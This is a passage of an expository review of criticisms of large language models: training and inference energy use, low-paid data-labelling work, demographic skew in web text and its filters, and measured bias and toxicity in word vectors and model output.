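Bender and colleagues were most concerned with who bears these burdens. Climate change harms poor and marginalised people first, while most language technology serves people who can afford a smart speaker and have an accent it can recognise. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They added that the same groups were also the most likely targets of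 prejudiced output from the models.

The claim about distribution is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to almost everything people in rich countries do with fossil fuel, so it doesn't show that language models were an especially bad use of it. They were a very small use in 2021. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that Bitcoin's emissions that year were at least 37 million tonnes, 67,000 times those from training GPT-3. A better defence of the argument is that researchers have more say over their own field than over Bitcoin. Strubell and colleagues thought training probably made up a substantial part of many language researchers' personal emissions.

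The two sides also disagreed about clean electricity. Strubell and colleagues objected that a renewable kilowatt-hour might be better used to heat a family's home. Patterson and colleagues considered this a fallacy, because Google's long-term contracts paid for new wind and solar farms rather than taking power from someone else. Which of them is right depends on how fast supply can grow, and in 2026 it is not keeping up everywhere. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that American developers who cannot get a grid connection are turning to on-site gas generators, and that 15 to 27 gigawatts of these may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

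Some of the costs are now local as well. A large data centre can require new power plants and lines, and other customers may end up paying for them. The IEA does not think this is inevitable, because a steady new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs where a region has spare capacity, and regulators decide who pays for upgrades. But when neighbours pay more for electricity so that people elsewhere can use a chatbot, that is a much more direct example of Bender's argument than the Maldives, because one can trace the cost to a particular building.

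At the cloud prices in the 2019 study, GPT-3's final training run would have cost between $2.6 million and $8.8 million. Strubell and colleagues warned that the cost of computing would confine this kind of research to companies and stifle ideas from everyone else. Patterson and colleagues agreed that the cost shut many researchers out. Strubell and colleagues proposed that governments build shared computing centres, and calculated that buying the hardware for their own project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it on demand. BLOOM, trained on publicly funded hardware, is an example of what their proposal can achieve.

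### Training or use

All of these estimates concern training. Bender and colleagues remarked in passing that for models in commercial service, the cost of inference (running a finished model) "might greatly outweigh that of training in the long run". There was already some evidence for this. Patterson and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that inference was 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, and a similar claim by Amazon, though both companies were describing machine learning in general, not language models.

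Whether running a model uses more energy than training it depends on how many people use it. BigScience's public service for BLOOM ran on 16 processors and emitted about 20 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a day, so it would have needed more than three years to match the emissions of the final training run. A popular chatbot could reach that point much sooner. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 for a typical one. That August, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24. At 0.3 watt-hours each, 4.3 billion queries use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did.

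The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres consume, but it could power as many as 3,000 GPT-3 training runs. The remark about inference was therefore right for widely used models, but the fear that each ordinary chatbot question is environmentally wasteful is mistaken.

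Ordinary questions also account for a shrinking share of AI's energy use. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but generating video, reasoning at length or working through a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Total demand has kept rising. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while use by those that specialise in AI rose 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and projects emissions of around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of those from the electricity sector. These totals include ordinary computing and do not separate training from inference.

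### The people who label the data

In theory, a language model needs no human labels, because the next word in the text serves as the answer. This may be one reason early critics wrote much more about electricity than about workers. Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computational social scientist, had described such workers in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Just Tech's *data work and its layers of invisibility* explains "ghost work" as the undervalued human labour behind websites and apps that look automatic. People do it in short tasks, through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or contractors such as Sama, and many workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earn less than $2 an hour.

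Large models increased the need for labelling work because their developers gather more web text than anyone can read, including descriptions of abuse and violence. To keep a model from repeating these descriptions, a developer can train a second program to recognise them, but people have to read and label the examples that program learns from.

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that, from late 2021, Sama's employees in Kenya had labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the employees took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their pay was not unusual locally, since the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour, but their work included reading about child abuse. Renting one processor of GPT-3's generation had cost up to $2.48 an hour in 2019. Some of the employees said that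 the work had scarred them, and Sama ended the contract months early.

Before that report, in October 2022, Gebru, Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli had complained in the Noema article *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that labour exploitation was "not central to the discourse" on AI ethics, although some workers took home as little as $1.46 an hour. They wanted researchers to support workers organising across borders. Their complaint applies to Gebru's own best-known paper, which recommends that developers set aside money for curating their data but has no section on the people who would do it.

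Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026 that the paper's main omission was data labour. That February, her *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026) had listed ghost work among the ways the industry dehumanises people and urged scholars to speak up about both "environmental impacts and exploitative labor practices".

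## How web text favours some people's views over others'

A person's opinion has to get through several stages of selection before a model can learn from it, and Bender and colleagues argue that people with socially dominant views have better odds at every stage. Even a collection as large as GPT-3's training data, they argue, need not contain everyone's views in roughly fair proportion. Other researchers, some of them from the same circle, have since tested the last stage, filtering, in detail.

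### From a person to the training data

Only people who are online can contribute to web text, and internet users are younger than the general population and live disproportionately in rich countries. Which sites they use also matters. OpenAI found GPT-2's training pages by following links on Reddit, and a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In recent surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

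The Reddit figures describe the people who chose the pages, not those who wrote them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open copy of GPT-2's training text and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. The young men on Reddit were largely sharing the work of professional journalists, who are also not typical of the population.

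People also have to stay on a site. Bender and colleagues cite a study of Twitter that found several cases in which people who received death threats had their accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who leave may set up a forum elsewhere, but a crawler (a program that collects pages by following links) is less likely to find a site that few others link to. Bender and colleagues give the example of a community of older bloggers in the US and Britain who write about age discrimination. Developers then filter what the crawler has collected.

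These losses multiply, as an invented example shows. Members of a group that makes up half the population are 0.5 times as likely as the other half to write online, the crawler is 0.8 times as likely to reach their pages, and the pages it reaches are 0.7 times as likely to pass the filter. For every document from the other half, the group contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 documents, so its share of the text is 0.28 / 1.28, or about 22%. Collecting ten times as much text at the same rates would leave that share unchanged.

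The paper goes further and says that, in US and British English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. The stages above do not establish this. For example, women's interests probably get less coverage on Wikipedia because few of its editors are women, but that is little evidence of how many of the male editors are misogynists.

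### What a list of banned words removed

Google trained T5 and Switch-C on a dataset called C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus). To build it, Google took the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web, and removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs. The list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Bender and colleagues predicted that filtering with it would also remove gay and transgender people's own writing, since the list includes words like "twink" that some gay men use about each other.

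Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), including Stochastic Parrots co-author Margaret Mitchell, tested the effect of C4's blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* by building the dataset with and without it. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. They then read a sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these harmless documents were about same-sex marriage.

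Dodge and colleagues also used a program, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, to estimate which variety of English each document resembled. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. Documents classed as African American English were therefore kept at about 0.62 times the rate of White-aligned ones (0.58 / 0.938), so the 0.7 in the invented example was not extreme.

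Even so, the word list explains little of the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the documents, and would make up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the loss came earlier or in other filters.

The classifier is also unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked native speakers to check C4 documents that it had classed as African American English. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% where it was over 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% may therefore partly reflect how the list treats pages about rap music, and the true share of African American English in C4 is probably well below 0.07%.

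C4 is also skewed towards the United States, which hosted 51.3% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues located. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US and Nigeria 0.03%, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a crude guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian business can rent space on an American server, but this is unlikely to explain all of the 3,000-to-one gap between the two countries.

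### What a quality filter keeps

OpenAI used a statistical filter for GPT-3 instead of a word list. It was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from ordinary web pages, and it scored each new page by how closely it resembled the first group. OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Most web pages don't come with information about their authors, but a school newspaper can be linked to census data through the school's address. They therefore ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers and compared the scores with that data.

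Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood variables explained 14% of the variation between schools. An article's topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

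The filter was also a poor measure of quality in the ordinary sense. It favoured text that resembled a newspaper or an encyclopaedia. Its scores did not differ between reliable and unreliable news sites, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found much the same on a larger scale in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about their work and location, and ran ten filters on the sites. One widely used set of rules, which rejects pages for faults such as repetition or too many symbols, removed 19% of legal sites and 47% of women's fashion sites, whose pages often consist of product names beside pictures. The same rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia, a much smaller difference. Programs that check whether a page is in English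 can also discard English pages from countries where another language is common, because they treat each page as being in only one language.

Both studies suggest that filters select mainly by subject and style. The filters remove more text from some social groups largely because those groups write about different subjects or in different styles, so a developer can disadvantage a group without having considered it.

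### Groups that others write about

A group can also appear often in web data but have little say in how it appears. The clearest evidence comes from audits of image datasets, which were built using the same methods as text datasets.

In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane examined two standard collections, ImageNet and Tiny Images. Tiny Images held about 80 million pictures sorted under nouns from a lexical database, and some of those nouns were racist and misogynistic slurs. In ImageNet's best-known subset, software detected at least 101,000 people, none of whom had agreed to be included. Through a guided search, Prabhu and Birhane found 62 pictures that they classed as misogynistic, including voyeuristic beach photographs and pictures taken up women's skirts. They could identify many of the women by name using a commercial face-search service.

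After press coverage of the audit, the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the explanation that there were too many pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels each, for people to recognise easily what was in them. (The early critics call this kind of problem documentation debt.)

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, which pairs 414 million images with captions from Common Crawl. They searched for captions containing certain words and counted how many of those entries also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "rape" or "hot" in the caption or web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture), 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun". These counts are rough, since "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel" if the search matched parts of words, and there is no figure for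 a neutral word to compare them with. But they also looked at the pictures, and found that innocent searches such as "Aunty" returned images that clearly came from pornographic sites. Although the exact share is uncertain, pornographers had supplied a good deal of what the dataset contained about South Asian and Latin American women.

Deas and colleagues had annotators review C4 documents with features of African American English, and the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by humans, and others were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect.

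### Whether a larger collection helps

An obvious objection is that larger collections also take in more minority voices. Deas and colleagues' counts for African American English make it possible to check:

| Dataset | Documents | Share in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (copy of GPT-2's data) | 8 million | 0.03% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
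| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

(The figures for the last two come from samples, and all of them rely on the unreliable classifier.)

FineWeb has about 6,000 times as many documents as OpenWebText but the same share, 0.03%, which supports Bender and colleagues' view that size does not guarantee diversity. However, that share is some 14 million documents in FineWeb and fewer than 3,000 in OpenWebText, so the objection is right about numbers. Whether the number or the share matters probably depends on the purpose. To interpret a dialect, a model needs enough examples of it. When nobody has asked for a particular outlook, what the model writes depends more on proportions, because training rewards it for matching the frequencies in the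 text.

Filtering seems to affect the share of African American English in a dataset more than the dataset's size does. Deas and colleagues tried 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than what they call White Mainstream English. But the version of C4 without the word list also contained more text that the annotators considered stereotyped, so dropping the filters isn't a simple remedy. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites evidence that more data can also worsen stereotyping, with larger image datasets strengthening the association of Black and Latino men with crime.

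### Value lock

Web text also goes out of date. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that systems built on a language model keep older, less inclusive ways of describing people after society has moved on. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and created or revised articles on earlier cases to present them as part of a pattern. A model trained on Wikipedia before then would have learned the older accounts. Training on newer text only partly solves this, because the press often ignores peaceful protests, and a movement that nobody writes about cannot affect a model.

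"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. This was too pessimistic, as OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 within three years of ChatGPT. The web text itself was also mostly recent, with Dodge and colleagues estimating that 92% of the pages in C4 dated from the decade before its collection.

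Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested for value lock more directly. They used 75 questions that the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, had asked in each of its last three rounds, between about 2005 and 2022. The models' answers were closest to those from the most recent round. This is evidence against a lag of ten or fifteen years, but it does not show whether models miss changes that happened after their training.

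Japan may be an exception. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models gave advice on personal dilemmas to people from ten countries. The advice for Japan was more collectivist than Japanese people's survey answers. The auditors think the models were repeating a traditional stereotype of Japan. If so, this would be a form of value lock that Bender and colleagues did not discuss, in which models repeat an outdated picture of one country, probably drawn in part from what outsiders have written about it.

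### Whose views current models reflect

Liu and colleagues also compared models' answers to 144 questions with survey responses from 66 countries. Each model assigned a percentage to each possible answer, and its score measured how closely these percentages matched a country's survey results, with 1 for a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four ordered answers, these scores mean the model's answers were off by an average of 0.3 of a step for Americans and 0.64 for Egyptians. Its scores varied across countries in a similar way to GPT-4's, and its score for China was not especially high. The amount of text in a country's language cannot fully explain the differences, since Mongolia and Slovakia scored surprisingly high.

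In the audit of personal dilemmas, all three models were more individualist on average than the people they were advising. The gap was by far the largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points compared with an overall mean of 0.76.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, doubt that anyone can measure a single model's outlook precisely. They asked twelve models from the US, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project ten survey questions, and plotted the answers on a standard map of national values. All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster. But making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models.

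Nguyen and Ahmad's 42% is the noise divided by the spread between models, so if all models share a Western outlook, the spread is small and the ratio is high. The figure is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but it casts little doubt on the lean they share.

Bender and colleagues' word "hegemonic" is too broad to describe the politics of web text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three models whose developers had published it. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were political, and among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that web text mainly amplifies the far right, although a collection can lean left overall and still contain more racism than an average person would write.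 It fits better with the school-newspaper study, in which articles from urban, educated and Democratic-leaning areas scored higher. In August 2026 Gebru repeated the original claim in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning*, calling Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male". The evidence for "Western" is now strong, but the evidence for the claim about white supremacist views is still thin.

Another objection is that developers can change a model's outlook after pre-training. Bender and colleagues accepted that fine-tuning on carefully chosen text might help. Users can shift a model too, as Liu and colleagues found when asking in a country's own language brought the answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of their comparisons. But someone has to make the adjustment, and fine-tuning does not necessarily counter the lean of the pre-training text. For the one model whose fine-tuning data Ceron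 and colleagues could examine, those data leaned further left than the pre-training text, by up to 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated strongly with the models' own (r = 0.88), and most of the models already had these stances before fine-tuning. With only eight issues, this does not prove cause, but it suggests that the choice of web text matters even after fine-tuning.

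Correcting the Western lean may also conflict with the critics' other aims. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, compared five models and found that those furthest from Western values, such as BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were also 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violated human rights principles, especially on gender. Some models agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is". Five models are too few to separate the effect of culture from that of other differences, such as how thoroughly the developers had fine-tuned them. Still, many people outside the West hold such views, and a developer who wants a model to represent everyone in proportion would have to decide how to handle those views.

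## How biased and abusive language passes from data to output

Bender and colleagues warned that language models would repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training text. The repetition follows directly from training, but the amplification depends largely on how a program uses the model's probabilities to choose words. In the detective example, "man" had a 12% chance and "woman" 4%. A program that draws words at random in these proportions will produce three male detectives for every female one, the same ratio as in the training text. A program that always picks the most likely word will never produce a female detective. Many programs fall between these two, discarding the least likely words (the last 10% of the probability, for instance) and drawing from the rest.

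Ranking can have a similar effect, since a slight preference for one group can put its members first every time. Researchers described this problem in word embeddings several years before GPT-3.

### Sexism in word vectors

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar contexts have similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular set of 300-number vectors learned from Google News articles. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to ..." by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker" and pairs fathers with doctors and mothers with nurses.

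Word vectors can absorb a gender stereotype from text that contains no sexist sentences. The vector for "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears. This is true even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unusual. Deleting openly sexist sentences from the training text would therefore probably leave much of the association in place.

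To show how vectors could worsen bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for computer science students at a university where the students' web pages are identical except for their names. The vectors place "John" closer than "Mary" to computing terms, so a search engine that used them would put John's page above Mary's. Even if the difference is small, Mary's page would come second in every such search. The researchers did not test a real search engine.

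As a remedy, they found the direction in the vector space that separates "she" from "he" and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", while leaving it in words such as "queen". Gender also affects associations between neutral words, which makes the problem harder. For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounts for 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball".

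### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test, to measure such associations. The original test times how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

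The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word *w* it computes

s(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to the words in A − average similarity of *w* to the words in B

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

In an invented example with two numbers per word, A contains only "man", with the vector (1, 0), and B contains only "woman", with the vector (0, 1). X contains "engineer" and "programmer", and Y contains "librarian" and "nurse". All the vectors have length 1, so a word's similarity to "man" is its first number and its similarity to "woman" is its second.

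| Word | Set | Vector | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | (0.96, 0.28) | +0.68 |
| programmer | X | (0.80, 0.60) | +0.20 |
| librarian | Y | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 |
| nurse | Y | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.68 |

The averages are +0.44 for X and −0.44 for Y, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.50, so d is about 1.76. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the test reshuffles the words between the sets and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can form two labelled pairs in only six ways, so a random shuffle would produce this split one time in six. The real tests used 12 to 64 target words.

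Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to word vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), as were European American names compared with African American names (d = 1.41). Male names were more associated with careers and female names with family (d = 1.81), and science was more associated with male terms than the arts were (d = 1.24). The researchers replicated every human bias they tried. They also found that associations were much stronger in the vectors than in raw counts of neighbouring words, so learning vectors is another way a system can sharpen patterns in its data.

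These effect sizes look misleadingly enormous by the standards of psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. The "subjects" here are words rather than people, and d can never exceed 2. Also, d measures how cleanly two sets of words separate rather than how far apart they are. If every s in the example were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would be too, and d would still be 1.76. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and others that the test systematically overestimates bias.

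Some of the associations were also accurate. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. Even so, an employer who used the vectors to sort applicants would be judging each woman by how many other women do the job.

### What models wrote about different groups

The next studies examined generated text rather than word vectors. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 complete ten sentence openings, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", replacing XYZ with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" or "the straight person". They collected 500 continuations for each group in each of two contexts, occupation and respect.

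Sheng and colleagues could not score GPT-2's sentences with ordinary sentiment software, which measures how positive the language is overall. Two such programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. They therefore defined "regard" as how a sentence makes readers think of the group it mentions. They had people label 360 sentences without seeing which group each was about, kept 302 with clear labels, and fine-tuned BERT on most of them to label the rest of GPT-2's output. The resulting classifier was right nearly 80% of the time, though they tested it on only 30 sentences.

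Black and gay people received more negative continuations than White and straight people about both work and respect. Women received more negative continuations than men about work, where "prostitute" came up often, but men received more about respect. An older Google model was less biased overall.

GPT-3's output was especially biased against Muslims. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the model the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations were violent, compared with about 15 when the opening said "Christians". The weapons and settings varied, which suggests that GPT-3 had learned a general association rather than memorized a few headlines. In a separate test, it completed "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with a word for terrorism 23% of the time. Its most frequent stereotype about Jews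 in the same test, money, came up 5% of the time.

The count of violent continuations is rough. Abid and colleagues classed a text as violent if it contained any of a list of words such as "bomb", "shot" and "ax", even as part of another word. By that rule, a story GPT-3 wrote about two Muslims ordering shots of vodka counts as violent. But the rule was the same for every religion, and there is no obvious reason why it would misclassify more texts about Muslims than about Christians, so it cannot explain a gap of about 50 points.

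Adding a sentence with a positive adjective to the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", cut the share of violent completions to 46% on average across 50 adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. The method seems to have worked mostly by changing the subject. "Luxurious" worked well because it turned the story towards money, while "calm" made little difference.

### Abuse from harmless prompts

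Both studies named a group in the prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) instead asked how often a model produced abuse when nothing in the prompt invited it. They took about 100,000 sentences from the open copy of GPT-2's training text, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. A commercial program, Perspective API, scored the prompts and the models' continuations from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

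For each prompt they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded whether at least one was toxic. If each continuation has a chance *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one among 25 is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

If the probability *p* that a model writes an unacceptable text is 3%, the probability of at least one in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. A model that writes acceptable text 97% of the time can therefore still fail at least once on more than half the prompts when it is run 25 times on each.

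| Model | At least one toxic text in 25, harmless prompts | The same, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, in the style of Wikipedia | 44% | 82% |

If all the harmless prompts had been equally risky, GPT-2's 48% would mean that about 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. Some prompts were riskier than others, so the true average was somewhat higher. That average is what matters to a person who asks for one sentence, but a company that serves millions of sentences is bound to produce some abuse. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for a product.

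The harmless prompts were not typical. Gehman and colleagues had deliberately included as many toxic sentences as civil ones, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by themselves. So at least 28,000 of the 77,000 harmless prompts, more than a third, were the openings of toxic sentences. Some broke off at phrases such as "full of", where an insult was a likely continuation. *GLaM* reports that human continuations of harmless prompts were also toxic fairly often, and attributes this to how the prompts were chosen. Without any prompt, which is a fairer test of its ordinary behaviour, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 33% of batches of 25. That corresponds to about 1.6% per text if the risk was constant.

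GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but its results were almost the same, so model size had little effect on abusive output by this measure. Gehman and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two models were trained on similar text.

They also examined GPT-2's training data. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, twice the share in the open copy, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 272,000 documents came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings. Users had shared at least 63,000 in forums that Reddit later banned or restricted, including 4,000 in a white supremacist forum. These counts are minimums because the researchers could trace only documents that were also in the open copy, fewer than a third of the 8 million in GPT-2's training data. Still, 4,000 is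 a very small share, and a link posted by white supremacists can lead to an ordinary news story.

No method of cleaning up GPT-2 removed the problem. Forbidding the words on the blocklist that Google used for C4 lowered the 48% figure only to 43%, since a model can be abusive without swearing. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal numbers at each word to steer it away from toxicity, lowered it to 17%. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 texts per prompt instead of 25, and generating fewer texts lowers the figure by itself.

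### Criticism from within the field

By 2020 there was a large literature on bias in language technology, but some early critics thought much of it was muddled. *Language (Technology) is Power* reviewed 146 papers and found that 16% gave only a vague reason for their work or none. Another 32% appeared to be motivated by a system's accuracy rather than by harm to anyone. Even papers with a clear purpose often did not explain who would be harmed and how.

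The term "racial bias" covered both word vectors that placed African American names near unpleasant words and a filter that rated African American English as offensive. The vectors affect how a system portrays Black people, whoever is writing, while the filter can remove what Black people post. A remedy for one problem will not necessarily help with the other.

Papers also often cited harms that they did not measure. Thirty gave unfair allocation as a reason for their work, usually supposing that stereotypes would affect the screening of job applications, but only four papers used techniques that addressed it. Blodgett and her colleagues wanted researchers to state which harm they meant, and to treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in themselves rather than speculate about lost jobs. In 2021 Blodgett and others examined four popular sets of test sentences for stereotyping and found that it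 was often unclear what the sets measured.

Toxicity scores can also be too high for harmless language. Perspective and similar programs learn from comments that people have labelled, and labellers who do not know African American English tend to mistake it for rudeness. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in abusive comments, so a program can learn to treat the words themselves as abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of using such labels to make a model less toxic.

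They applied four methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average penalty per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method, GeDi, has adjustable strength. At zero strength, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

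Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the cleaned-up models' continuations with the original's. The crowdworkers found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but that the continuations tended to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English. This is strong evidence that the methods of 2021 protected some readers but made the models less useful to some users. The trade-off came from the labels rather than the aim of reducing abuse, so better labels could in principle avoid it.

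### What human feedback changed

From 2022, developers relied increasingly on human feedback, such as the rankings of replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. This greatly reduced the most obvious bias and abuse. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the "Two Muslims walked into a" experiment on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. They saw few violent continuations, but the number rose sharply when they replaced "Muslims" with common Muslim names. Names of Muslim celebrities known for something peaceful had less of this effect, perhaps because the model associated them with something besides their religion.

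A follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), likewise found that the improvement was mostly limited to prompts that mentioned religion openly, and that even for those prompts it was much weaker in ChatGPT.

Dialect is a subtler cue than a name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The two sets had the same meaning in some tests and were unrelated in others. These prompts never mentioned race. The researchers recorded which adjectives each model associated with the writer, and separately asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

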